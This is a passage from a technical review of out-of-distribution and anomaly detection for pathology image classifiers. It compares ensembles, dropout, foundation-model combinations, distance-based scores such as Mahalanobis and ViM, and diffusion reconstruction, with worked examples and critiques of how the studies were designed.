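| Standard network | 84.2% (77.5–91.3) | 45.2% (25.1–65.4) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.3% (81.5–94.1) | 48.3% (26.9–68.2) |
| Ensemble of ten | 86.8% (79.9–92.9) | 43.4% (24.0–62.5) |
| Multi-head network, ten heads | 91.7% (86.3–96.5) | 28.9% (12.0–46.2) |

The positive class for the last column isn't specified, so the column is useful for comparing the four methods with each other but not with other studies.

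The multi-head network did best on both measures, but the intervals overlap widely. Specialization also had a small effect. According to the conference abstract, the meta-loss raised the AUROC from 87.4% to 88.7%, so multi-head networks were about level with the ensemble even without it. The abstract also gives dropout an AUROC of 86.5%, slightly below the ensemble, but the published version gives 88.3%, slightly above it. Because their order changed between versions, the study is weak evidence that either dropout or the ensemble is better.

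The result seems to depend on both the unseen tumor and the method. A standard network reached 84.2% on lymphoma, while that of Thagaard and colleagues reached only 64.1% on squamous carcinoma. A likely reason is that lymphoma resembles both training classes. It consists of immune cells, like most of a normal lymph node, but the cells are abnormal, like those in a metastasis. Evidence for both labels moves the probabilities toward 50%, which raises the entropy. Squamous carcinoma resembles only the tumor class, so the networks label it confidently.

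*Predictive uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (Linmans, Elfwing and colleagues, 2023), a larger study from the same group, tested detection of diffuse large B-cell lymphoma in lymph nodes and colon tissue in prostate biopsies. Multi-head networks trained for diversity beat deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs that resembled the training data, while deep ensembles were best at detecting inputs that were very different from it.

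The shared body of the multi-head network probably explains this pattern. Separately trained networks each extract their own features, and nothing in training determines how they represent tissue unlike any training image, so their predictions for far cases can vary widely. The heads of a multi-head network all receive the same features, so if the body represents an unfamiliar patch much like a familiar one, every head will probably make the same mistake. The multi-head network has the advantage on near cases. Separate networks tend to learn the same main distinction and apply it to anything similar, while specialized heads may respond differently to a small departure from the training tissue. To choose between the two designs on this basis, a hospital would have to know what kind of unfamiliar tissue to expect.

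Both studies trained patch classifiers, which need a pathologist to outline the tumor on each training slide. A University of British Columbia thesis, *Uncertainty estimation of weakly supervised predictive models for out-of-distribution detection*, adapted the idea to multiple instance learning, which needs only slide-level labels. Its model has several branches instead of heads, and the meta-loss again improved detection of unfamiliar slides.

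### A lung cancer model on other organs

A laboratory has to choose a threshold before it knows which unfamiliar slides it will receive. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) tested Monte Carlo dropout under this condition in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*. They trained a model on 941 TCGA slides to distinguish lung adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, set the thresholds using only training data, and then applied the model to 7,171 slides of tumors from other organs.

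Their method works in two stages:

1. The network processes each patch 30 times with dropout on. The standard deviation of the 30 predictions is the patch's uncertainty.
2. The software discards patches above a first threshold and averages the uncertainty of the rest. If the average is above a second threshold, it marks the slide as low-confidence.

Dolezal and colleagues set each threshold at the value that best separates correct from incorrect predictions, defined as the one with the highest Youden index (J = sensitivity + specificity − 1). They calculated the thresholds by cross-validation within the training data, repeatedly setting aside some slides to measure errors on. Earlier studies had often picked a threshold after looking at the uncertainty of the test slides, which makes a method look better than it would be in practice.

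| Tumors from other organs | Slides | Low confidence | Labeled with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 700 | 34.0% | 66.0% |
| Adenocarcinoma | 2,456 | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Neither type | 4,015 | 78.5% | 21.5% |

The last row is the clearest test, because neither label could be correct. The model still labeled 862 of these 4,015 slides with high confidence, calling 412 of them squamous cell carcinoma and 450 adenocarcinoma. It marked the other 79% as low-confidence, compared with about 18% of familiar lung cancers in cross-validation. A laboratory that relied on the confidence threshold would still have accepted a wrong diagnosis for about one in five of these slides.

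Dolezal and colleagues count the first two rows as a success. When the model was confident, it correctly classified 99.8% of the squamous carcinomas and 95.2% of the adenocarcinomas, although the tumors came from organs such as the cervix, colon and prostate. That is impressive for telling the two types apart, but less reassuring if the labels mean lung cancer. Tumors from other organs often spread to the lung, and a model that confidently labels a colon metastasis "lung adenocarcinoma" identifies the cell type correctly but gets the origin wrong, when treatment depends on both. If all 7,171 slides count as unfamiliar, the model made confident predictions on 2,782 of them, or 39%.

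Differences between hospitals may also have contributed to the alarms, since some of the hospitals that supplied TCGA's slides of other tumors supplied no lung cancer slides. Dolezal and colleagues normalized the stains, but normalization doesn't fully remove the differences between hospitals' slides.

Dolezal and colleagues also used a generative network to make artificial images halfway between the two lung cancers, then added slides made from these images to the training data with random labels. No more than 0.8% of the artificial slides received a high-confidence label. Dropout thus caught images between the two classes very well, although the random labels had also trained the network to be uncertain about such images.

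The team also mapped real patches by the similarity of their features. One group of low-confidence patches lay far from the boundary between the two cancers, and all 36 that pathologists examined there appeared benign, mostly lung and connective tissue. The training patches came only from areas that pathologists had outlined as tumor, so they included little normal lung. Dropout can therefore produce low confidence on some tissue that isn't a mixture of the known classes. But the researchers chose this group for its low confidence, so it doesn't show how many benign patches received a confident cancer label.

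### Why mistakes are easier to catch

Much of the case for ensembles rests on a different task, identifying familiar slides that the model has labeled wrongly. A laboratory can rank predictions by uncertainty, send the most uncertain ones to a pathologist and accept the rest. Suppose a model labels 100 patches and gets 10 wrong. If the 20 most uncertain patches include 7 of the 10 mistakes, sending those 20 to a pathologist leaves 77 correct labels out of 80, which raises the model's accuracy on the labels it keeps from 90% to 96%.

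Mehrtens and colleagues tested this on 50 lymph node slides from the five Dutch centers of the Camelyon collection. They trained on some centers and tested on others, once with scanners that also appeared in training and once with new scanners. Besides ensembles and dropout, they tried test-time augmentation, which runs altered copies of an image through one network, and variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight. They also built ensembles of each method.

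Rejecting uncertain patches improved accuracy for almost every method, including a single standard network. Most of the gain came from rejecting the first 20% of patches. No method was best throughout, but ensembles were the most consistent. Mehrtens and colleagues also averaged accuracy over all rejection rates, counting tumor and normal tissue equally. On centers with new scanners, this average was 94.0% for a single network and 96.4% for an ensemble. On new centers with familiar scanners, the two were almost equal, at 93.8% and 93.5%.

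Several methods were more accurate on the new centers than on the training centers, which surprised Mehrtens and colleagues. There were only two test slides from each training center, so a few difficult slides may have lowered those results.

They also tried to predict microsatellite instability, a genetic feature that affects treatment, from whole slides of colorectal cancer. Rejecting uncertain slides again improved accuracy, and ensembles again helped, but dropout did not improve on a standard model. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* also rates dropout as the least suitable method for detecting mistakes and ensembles as the best, but found that even ensembles added little to the softmax probability of a single network.

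Mehrtens and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to mean slides from new centers. Every patch still showed either breast cancer or normal lymph node tissue, so one of the two labels was always correct. The patches with the most uncertain predictions often lay at the edge of a tumor and contained both kinds of tissue. Such patches produce intermediate probabilities, which entropy detects well. A model may not place an unseen tumor near the boundary between the known classes, so a method's success at finding mistakes is weak evidence that it will detect new diseases.

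The two abilities can even conflict. In the experiments of Thagaard and colleagues, mixup was by far the best method at flagging squamous carcinoma. But on the colon slides, its uncertainty separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of only 71.5%, compared with 78.6% for the ensemble and 76.7% for the standard network. Mixup was also the least accurate classifier on all three adenocarcinoma test sets.

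### Disagreement among foundation models

The studies from 2020 to 2023 used convolutional networks that predate most pathology foundation models, so their results mainly show what those networks could do. Oh and colleagues later compared ensembles with scores from single models under stricter test conditions. Earlier ensembles were built by training one architecture several times from different random weights. By 2026, researchers were also combining foundation models that different organizations had trained on different slides by different methods, which should make the models less likely to share the same errors.

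Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Foundation Models Disagree*, argue that an uncertainty estimate based on a single foundation model leaves out the uncertainty from choosing that model. If the model's representation misses something important about a slide, repeated predictions from it can be consistent, confident and wrong. Their method, CALIFUSE, trains a separate slide classifier on each of five foundation models and combines the outputs.

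Half of the CALIFUSE confidence comes from the models' decisions about the slide as a whole. The other half comes from how much the predictions vary across parts of the slide and across models, measured with the same formula as mutual information. Shen and colleagues tested combinations of three, four and five models on seven tasks, including sarcoma and brain tumor subtyping. In all 21 cases, CALIFUSE was better at ranking wrong predictions below correct ones than either the best single model or a plain average.

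The plain average was a fairly weak baseline because it averaged the models' confidence scores as well as their probabilities. If five models each have very high confidence, their average confidence is high even when their predictions conflict. The entropy of the averaged probabilities, the usual score for a deep ensemble, would have revealed the disagreement.

When all the models choose the same label, CALIFUSE bases the decision half of its score on only the most confident one, which could make it worse at detecting unseen tumors. Suppose five models give an unseen tumor the same wrong label, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Their average is about 0.80, with an entropy of 0.73 bits, which might be high enough to flag the tumor. The decision half uses only the 0.99, which has an entropy of 0.08 bits. The other half of the score reflects some of the variation, but in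 this example the disagreement amounts to only 0.10 bits. The rule may work well on familiar slides, where agreement usually means that the label is right. Shen and colleagues did not hold out a tumor type, so their results don't show how it performs when every available label is wrong.

Tchokponhoue and colleagues also combined five foundation models, in a system called DICE, but trained the classifiers together. Each classifier learns from the correct label and also receives a penalty for differing from the other four. The researchers prove that the mutual information for a slide can't exceed a fixed multiple of this penalty:

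MI ≤ [(K − 1) / K²] · total disagreement penalty

where K is the number of models. With five models the multiple is 0.16. Training that reduces the penalty therefore also limits how much the models can disagree.

Penalizing disagreement does the opposite of the meta-loss, which makes heads specialize. It need not ruin the novelty signal, because training reduces the penalty only on training slides, and the penalty may still be large on an unseen tumor. But classifiers that have learned to agree could also agree on tissue where they should disagree. Tchokponhoue and colleagues acknowledge that too much alignment may harm the uncertainty estimates.

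Their results partly support that concern. They trained two versions of DICE on one Camelyon collection of lymph nodes and tested them on another. One was the full version, and the other was a simpler one that aligns only the predictions, not the underlying representations. The simpler version was best at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. A random wrong prediction had higher entropy than a random correct one about 83% of the time, a higher rate than with dropout or a conventional deep ensemble. On prostate cancer grading, where the training and test images came from the same collection, the full version did best, at about 82%.

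As with CALIFUSE, every test slide had a correct label. PICTURE, a brain tumor system that Tchokponhoue and colleagues describe as related work, combines several foundation models to distinguish glioblastoma from diseases that mimic it. In addition to disagreement among the models, it uses a separate detector that estimates how probable a slide's features are under the training data.

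## Do feature distances recognize unseen tissue?

When every network in an ensemble confidently gives an unseen tumor the same label, neither their probabilities nor their level of disagreement shows that the tumor is new. The tumor's representation inside a network may still differ from those of the training images, and distance-based detectors measure this difference, usually with a single network.

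### Three ways to measure distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the center of a group, relative to how widely the group spreads in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to trained classifiers in four steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its representation f(x).
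2. Average the representations of each class c to find the class center μ_c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the representations of all classes spread around their own centers.
4. For a new image, compute the distance to every class center and keep the smallest.

The resulting novelty score is a squared distance:

M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

If the directions are uncorrelated, this means dividing the deviation in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction, squaring the results and adding them up. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape.

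Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption on a network trained on everyday photographs and found that the clouds were not bell-shaped. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales every representation to length one, measures the distance from the new image to each training image, and takes the distance to the k-th nearest as the novelty score:

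r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖

Here z is the scaled representation of the new image, and z₍k₎ is that of its k-th nearest training image. With k = 50, a few odd training images can't make an unfamiliar image look familiar.

Sun and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They reported that nearest neighbors accepted an average of 29.2% of unfamiliar images, a measure called FPR95, while Mahalanobis distance accepted 37.9%. Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five sets of unfamiliar images, but its average was worse because it accepted 68% and 84% of the images in the other two.

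Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, combines a distance with the classifier's raw scores, which machine learning researchers call logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from the observation that familiar representations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The method then works as follows:

1. Find the main directions of variation among the training representations, measured from a reference point that depends on the classifier's weights.
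2. Remove the part of a new representation that lies along those directions. What remains is the residual.
3. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant α to get z₀, the raw score of an imaginary extra label, "unfamiliar". The constant makes the average z₀ on training images equal to the average of their highest ordinary raw scores.
4. Include z₀ in the softmax. The probability of the extra label is the novelty score.

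ViM(x) = exp(z₀) / [exp(z₀) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The lung model from the first section, which couldn't distinguish a small-cell carcinoma from a typical adenocarcinoma, shows why this can help. Suppose both slides have a z₀ of 5, and a third slide shows an unseen tumor with ordinary raw scores but a residual twice as long.

| Slide | Raw scores | z₀ | Probability of "adenocarcinoma" without ViM | ViM score |
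|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adenocarcinoma | 5 and 3 | 5 | 88% | 46.8% |
| Small-cell carcinoma | −3 and −5 | 5 | 88% | 99.96% |
| Another unseen tumor | 5 and 3 | 10 | 88% | 99.2% |

Only the order of the scores matters, even though the familiar slide's 46.8% looks high. ViM ranks both tumors as novel, the small-cell carcinoma because its raw scores are low and the other because its residual is long.

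The three methods need different things from the training data, apart from the labels that developers use to train the network itself.

| Method | What it keeps from the training data | Uses class labels | Uses the classifier's raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class centers and one covariance matrix | Yes | No |
| Nearest neighbor | The representation of every training image | No | No |
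| ViM | Main directions of variation and α | No | Yes |

All three also need the new image's representation. Oh and colleagues point out that this can be an obstacle in pathology, because training images may be confidential and a commercial product may not give access to its representations.

### How the training slides set the scale

Plain distance can rank a familiar tumor type from a new hospital as more novel than an unseen tumor type, as the section on stains and scanners showed. Mahalanobis distance can correct this without changing the network, but only if the training slides are varied enough.

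Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated axes, one for stain and one for morphology (the shape and arrangement of the cells). A new scanner moves a familiar tumor 4 units along the stain axis. A new tumor lies 3 units away along the morphology axis.

| | Training slides from one laboratory | Training slides from many laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of stain | 1 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of morphology | 1 | 1 |
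| Distance of the familiar tumor on a new scanner | 4/1 = 4 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Distance of the new tumor | 3/1 = 3 | 3/1 = 3 |

With data from only one laboratory, the harmless slide from a new scanner scores as more novel than the slide with the new tumor, so any threshold that flags the tumor also flags the harmless slide. A threshold of 2 separates the two correctly when the data come from many laboratories.

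Varied training slides also help the other two methods. With a nearest-neighbor detector, a slide from a new scanner is more likely to land near a training slide from a similar laboratory, even though the detector doesn't rescale the axes. ViM might treat stain as a main direction of variation and remove it, which would leave a residual of 0 for the new scanner and 3 for the new tumor.

The correction would make it harder to detect a tumor that differs from the training slides mainly in how darkly it stains. The tumor's features would shift along the stain axis, where a shift of 3 units now counts as only 0.75.

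Adding laboratories helps Mahalanobis distance only if each class comes from several of them. Suppose one laboratory supplied all the adenocarcinomas and another all the squamous carcinomas. The covariance matrix describes the spread around each class center, so the difference between the laboratories would move the two centers apart without widening either class. The standard deviation along the stain axis would still be 1, and an adenocarcinoma 4 units from its class center along that axis could still look new.

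### Held-out tissue in two public collections

Oh and colleagues tested all three methods on the held-out classes described in the first section, from the breast tumor collection BreakHis and the colorectal collection NCT-CRC. They trained each network ten times for every choice of held-out classes and averaged the results.

The study compared an ensemble of four networks with nine scores that each need only one network. Three of the nine were the distance-based methods. The other six were the highest softmax probability, a generalized entropy, the highest raw score, a comparison with each class's average probabilities, a score based on gradients, and an energy score that combines all the raw scores after limiting unusually large features.

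The table gives selected results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on 19 million unlabeled TCGA patches with the SwAV method, then trained on the two collections. The last two columns show how well each score finds wrong predictions on corrupted images.

| Score | New tissue, BreakHis (AUROC) | New tissue, NCT-CRC (AUROC) | Errors, BreakHis (rejection ratio) | Errors, NCT-CRC (rejection ratio) |
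|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 79.4% | 80.9% | 34.1% | 61.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.4% | 87.5% | 33.4% | 51.6% |
| Nearest neighbor | 75.4% | 87.0% | 33.7% | 60.7% |
| ViM | 86.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% | 53.2% |
| Ensemble entropy | 83.9% | 84.4% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| Ensemble mutual information | 77.1% | 78.6% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

ViM was best at recognizing new tissue in both collections, even though the ensemble used four networks. Its lead of 2.5 points on BreakHis would be weak evidence by itself, and one reviewer of the paper noted that Oh and colleagues didn't report how much the results varied between runs. But the study tested 14 combinations of network and pretraining on both collections, and ViM beat ensemble entropy in 23 of the 28 comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same images, so they aren't independent, but a lucky result from one network is unlikely to explain ViM's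 advantage.

Nearest-neighbor distance was much less consistent. It nearly matched ViM on colorectal tissue but did worse than the highest softmax probability on breast tumors. The breast classes are subtypes of benign and malignant tumors, which may overlap more in the representation than fat, mucus and muscle do.

### Errors on corrupted images

The prediction rejection ratio in the last two columns comes from *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019). It imagines an expert who corrects a model's predictions one at a time, starting with the most uncertain. A curve shows how many errors remain after each correction, and the ratio compares this curve with random and perfect ordering:

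ratio = (area under random curve − area under detector's curve) / (area under random curve − area under perfect curve)

Suppose a model makes ten predictions, two of them wrong, and the detector ranks the wrong ones first and fourth in uncertainty. The areas are 10 for random ordering, 2 for perfect ordering and 4 for the detector, so the ratio is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2), or 75%. If the detector ranked the two wrong predictions last, the ratio would be −100%.

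The ratio defined this way always equals 2 × AUROC − 100%, where AUROC is the chance that a random wrong prediction is more uncertain than a random correct one. In the example, the wrong prediction is more uncertain in 14 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5% and the ratio is again 75%. Oh and colleagues chose the ratio because they consider AUROC sensitive to the model's accuracy, but the ratio can't remove a bias that AUROC has. Converting the ratios to AUROC makes the table easier to read. For example, the ensemble's 62.6% on NCT-CRC corresponds to an AUROC of 81.3%.

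The ranking reverses for finding errors, where ensemble entropy beat ViM in 26 of the 28 comparisons. The difference was especially large on the breast images for a vision transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to one another. Its ensemble entropy had a rejection ratio of 48.0%, against 17.3% for ViM and 9.8% for Mahalanobis distance. Yet on new tissue, ViM and the ensemble were nearly equal for the same network, at 82.1% and 81.6%.

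A likely reason is that blurring a patch can move its representation a long way without changing the predicted label, so the distance score rises even though the prediction is correct. But a patch on the border between two familiar classes may have an ordinary representation and still get the wrong label. Oh and colleagues similarly suggest that new tissue is easier to recognize from the full representation, while errors are easier to recognize from the final output.

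They conclude that no single detector is best at both tasks. They suggest that ViM for new tissue and the highest softmax probability for errors could replace an ensemble with much less computation, though the ensembles always classified more accurately. This is a reasonable starting point, but in a clinic, unseen tissue and poor scans arrive in the same queue, so a laboratory would have to apply both scores to every slide and set a threshold for each. Both thresholds would add false alarms.

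### Pretraining and architecture

The network's initial weights often mattered more than the choice of score. On the breast tumors, a ResNet-50 that started from random weights reached an AUROC of 62.3% with ViM, while the same architecture reached 81.1% to 86.4% with three kinds of pathology pretraining.

Pretraining on everyday photographs gave inconsistent results. On BreakHis, ResNet-50 had a classification accuracy of 43.8% with this pretraining, compared with 73.3% when trained from random weights, and the pretrained ViM did no better than guessing. But a vision transformer pretrained on photographs did very well on colorectal tissue, with an AUROC of 90.7% using ensemble entropy.

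Oh and colleagues were also surprised by two models trained on pairs of images and text. QuiltNet was trained on a million pairs with H&E images, and BiomedCLIP on 15 million biomedical pairs that, according to Oh and colleagues, included no H&E. But on BreakHis, BiomedCLIP reached an AUROC of 80.8% with ViM, compared with 66.1% for QuiltNet. QuiltNet's accuracy on familiar tumors was only 60.2%, compared with 95.5% for BiomedCLIP. The further training apparently worked badly for QuiltNet, perhaps because one training recipe did not suit every model, so the result is weak evidence that H&E pretraining is unhelpful.

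To compare architectures fairly, the researchers pretrained four networks the same way on about 272,000 labeled patches from 32 cancer types. On colorectal tissue, the networks' accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points, but ViM's AUROC ranged from 82.7% with ResNet-50 to 92.8% with ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network. With the two transformers, it reached 92.0% and 92.7%. A laboratory that chose among these networks by accuracy alone could end up with a much weaker detector.

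All of these networks classified patches. Kahya and colleagues later compared 40 existing detectors on the representations of whole slides.

### How realistic were the tests?

The corrupted images came from a procedure in Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, which adds nine kinds of artificial damage to pathology images. The tissue and the correct label stay the same, so any new error must come from the damage. A real change of laboratory is more complicated because it can alter section thickness, dye, color processing and sharpness together.

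Oh and colleagues also did not test whether new tissue scores higher than familiar tissue from a new scanner. Their first task compared new tissue with clean images of familiar tissue, and their second compared right and wrong predictions on corrupted images of familiar tissue. A detector could still have done well on the first task if it scored every image of familiar tissue from a new scanner above every image of new tissue.

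A more specific problem with NCT-CRC is that color alone is often enough to identify the tissue type. In *NCT-CRC-HE*, Ignatov and Malivenko (2024) classified patches into nine tissue types with 53.8% accuracy using only each patch's average red, green and blue values, compared with 11% for guessing. A color histogram, which records how often each color value occurs but nothing about the shape of cells, reached 82.2%.

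Some of this color difference is biological, since fat looks pale and clusters of immune cells look dark. But Ignatov and Malivenko also found differences unrelated to tissue. Many patches of fat and background had severe JPEG compression damage, while patches of debris and normal mucosa had little. Most background patches were corrupted, and almost half of the debris patches in the test set had an artificial blue tint. Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, also describe class-dependent colors and uneven distortions in the collection.

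These flaws affect every round of the held-out test. The table lists the tissue types left out in each round and the color histogram's accuracy when trained on all nine types.

| Round | Held-out tissue and histogram accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fat 94%, immune cells 90%, normal mucosa 61% |
| 2 | Background 100%, mucus 92%, tumor-associated connective tissue 46% |
| 3 | Debris 58%, muscle 55%, tumor 90% |

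A novelty detector has no examples of the held-out types, so it won't necessarily pick up the same color cues. But it could flag fat because of compression or background because of corruption, and either would count in the test as recognizing new tissue. Distance scores may benefit most from this, because they can respond to unusual image properties that don't affect the classifier's choice of label.

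Models trained on this collection may also transfer poorly. *STARC-9* (2025), which introduces another colorectal dataset, reports that models trained on NCT-CRC or on a stomach cancer collection were less than 90% accurate on separate slides from Stanford. Ignatov and Malivenko reached 97.7% accuracy on NCT-CRC's own test set with a small network pretrained on photographs.

The AUROC values near 90% on NCT-CRC are therefore probably too optimistic for slides from a clinic. ViM's lead over the ensemble is more credible, because it also appeared in 13 of the 14 comparisons on the breast tumors. Oh and colleagues describe splitting BreakHis 4:1 by image rather than by patient. If images from one patient were in both the training and test sets, test images of familiar tissue would resemble the training images more than they should. This would particularly favor nearest-neighbor distance, but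 that method did poorly on BreakHis, so any such effect was probably modest.

### Classifiers that take distance into account

The scores discussed so far are added to a network after training, whereas a distance-aware classifier learns during training to become less certain as an image moves away from the training data. *Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology* (Goetz, 2022) compared one such method with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on clinical data, and the distance-aware method did best. But all the methods made worse predictions and gave less reliable probabilities on novel samples. Goetz also found that rejecting uncertain samples had clear limits as a safeguard.

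*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (Meleti and Nirschl, 2026) tested an ordinary network with two changes. The first limits how strongly each layer can stretch the differences between images, which helps keep distances in the representation meaningful. The second replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Each image needs only one pass through the network, which took about 0.21 milliseconds, compared with 1.46 for ten passes with dropout.

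One model was trained on white blood cells and another on amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease. Each was then tested on whether it could flag images from other collections.

| Training images | Images to flag | Ordinary network | Distance-aware network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells from another laboratory | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| Blood cells | Colorectal tissue (larger collection) | 39.4% | 99.8% |
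| Amyloid plaques | Amyloid plaques from another collection | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| Amyloid plaques | Colorectal tissue (larger collection) | 66.4% | 84.5% |

In the second row, the ordinary network was usually more confident about colorectal tissue than about the blood cells it was trained on, but the distance-aware network almost never made that mistake.

The study counts the first row as a success, although the images show the same kind of cell as the training images. If the classifier still labeled them correctly, an AUROC of 98.1% would mean that the detector ranked nearly every useful prediction from the second laboratory as suspicious. The 44.8% for plaques could be the better result despite being lower, because both plaque collections use the same labels. The blood cell collections also differed from each other in appearance much more than the plaque collections did. Their Fréchet Inception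 Distance, a measure of how much two image collections differ, was 307, compared with 57 for the plaques. The detector seems to have responded to this visual difference rather than to whether a correct label existed.

### A separate threshold for each class

A detector also needs a threshold, but typical scores can differ widely between familiar classes. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, encountered this problem while screening mouse livers for drug damage. Their model labels each pixel as healthy tissue or one of several known lesions, and they use a Mahalanobis score to flag pixels that fit none of these classes.

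Suppose the familiar data contain 9,900 healthy pixels and 100 pixels of a rare known lesion, and every lesion pixel scores higher than every healthy one. A single threshold that accepts 99% of the pixels would accept all the healthy ones and reject the entire lesion as unknown. Graf and colleagues therefore let the model predict a class first, then measure the distance to only that class's center and compare it with a threshold for that class.

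They held out two categories from training. One was apoptosis, a form of cell death that affects single cells and closely resembles familiar tissue. The other was staining and processing artifacts. The figures combine both categories.

| Outcome, as a share of pixels | One threshold | Class thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Known lesion marked as unknown | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| Held-out category labeled as a known lesion | 0.7% | 10.5% |
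| Held-out category labeled as healthy | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Class thresholds produced far fewer false alarms on known lesions than a single threshold, but the model gave known labels to far more of the held-out pixels. Part of this change may come from a looser acceptance rate, because each version used the rate that worked best on validation data, 98.6% for the single threshold and 99.6% for the class thresholds.

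This trade-off is sensible in toxicology, because a pathologist needs to see any lesion, even if the software mislabels it. Using the highest softmax probability was far less safe, because the model labeled about 30% of the held-out pixels as healthy. In tumor diagnosis, however, labeling an unknown disease as a known one is the error that a novelty detector should prevent.

The system also flagged some healthy liver in which the cells stored little glycogen, a form of sugar. Such tissue looks denser and pinker than most of the healthy training tissue, so Graf and colleagues don't regard these flags as errors. But "healthy" was still the correct label, so they are the same kind of false alarm that a new stain can cause. All the slides came from one type of scanner and one organ, so the study doesn't show how often the system would flag healthy liver from another laboratory.

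### Distances between a representation and its reconstruction

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, combine the idea of a residual with Mahalanobis distance. They train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a representation and then reconstructs it, on familiar images only. Unfamiliar representations should be harder to reconstruct. The residual r is the original representation minus the reconstruction, and the score is

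MaRS(x) = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where Σ is now the covariance of the residuals on familiar images. A large reconstruction error therefore counts for little in a direction where such errors are common. Suppose familiar residuals have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. An error of 2 in the first direction contributes 2²/4 = 1 to the score, while an error of only 1 in the second contributes 1²/0.25 = 4.

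The researchers tested this on MIDOG, a collection of H&E images in which a model must tell dividing cells from other cells. They used a general-purpose vision transformer without adapting it to pathology. The table gives the AUROC for separating each set from familiar images.

| Score | Different imaging device | Other tumors or species |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| ViM | 45.8% | 47.0% |
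| Nearest neighbor | 90.9% | 80.1% |
| Plain residual | 92.1% | 82.9% |
| Mahalanobis, scaled representations | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| MaRS | 93.4% | 83.4% |

ViM was the strongest method for new tissue in Oh and colleagues' experiments, but it did no better than guessing in Di Salvo and colleagues' experiments. The plain residual, which resembles the distance part of ViM, worked well there, so the problem probably came from the classifier's raw scores. Di Salvo and colleagues trained only one layer on top of a fixed network, whereas Oh and colleagues trained the whole network for its task. ViM therefore seems a risky choice when the classifier is weak.

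Every method that detected the shifts at all was better at detecting a new device than at detecting other tumors or species. A detector meant to ignore harmless changes of equipment should do the opposite. The results for other tumors and species also do not clearly measure detection of unseen labels, because a dividing cell has the same label in any tumor or species.

The two-axis example may explain this. If the familiar images vary little in how the device renders them, MaRS and Mahalanobis distance will magnify any change in that direction. Training on images from several devices might restore the right order, but the experiment did not vary the number of devices.

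## Can a model trained only on normal tissue find unseen disease?

Most of the detectors described so far start from a classifier trained to distinguish several labeled tissue types. Anomaly detection doesn't need those labels. Developers train a model on normal tissue alone, and a new patch's novelty score measures how poorly it fits what the model has learned. This approach suits pathology because normal slides are plentiful, while examples of many diseases are scarce.

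A model trained only on normal tissue has never seen any disease, even a common one. Researchers can therefore test this approach on breast cancer metastases, for which large annotated collections exist. Such a test shows whether the model can find a disease that was missing from its training data, but not whether it could tell a rare disease from a common one.

### Redrawing a patch as normal tissue

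Many early versions used an autoencoder, as MaRS does, but applied it to the image itself. They scored novelty by the difference between the original image and its reconstruction. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images*, explain that the amount of compression is hard to get right because strong compression blurs normal tissue too, while weak compression may let the autoencoder copy the tumor. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and Lundström (2021), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection in digital pathology using GANs*, used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which can produce sharper images, and improved on earlier GAN-based methods.

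More recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images:

1. During training, the software adds random noise to normal patches, and the network learns to predict that noise.
2. At test time, the software adds noise to a new patch until much of the detail is gone.
3. The network removes the noise in many small steps. Where the noise has hidden the original, the network fills in the kind of tissue it learned from normal slides.
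4. The software compares the result with the original patch. The difference is the novelty score.

For a single pixel with value x, the noisy value is

y = a · x + b · ε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. If the network estimates the noise as ε′, its reconstruction of the pixel is (y − b · ε′)/a.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. A pixel in a dark tumor nucleus has the value −0.5 and receives noise of 0.5, so its noisy value is 0.1. A perfect estimate of the noise would restore −0.5. But a network trained only on normal tissue might be biased toward paler pixels and estimate the noise as 0.2. The reconstruction is then −0.1, and its squared difference from the original value, 0.16, adds to the novelty score.

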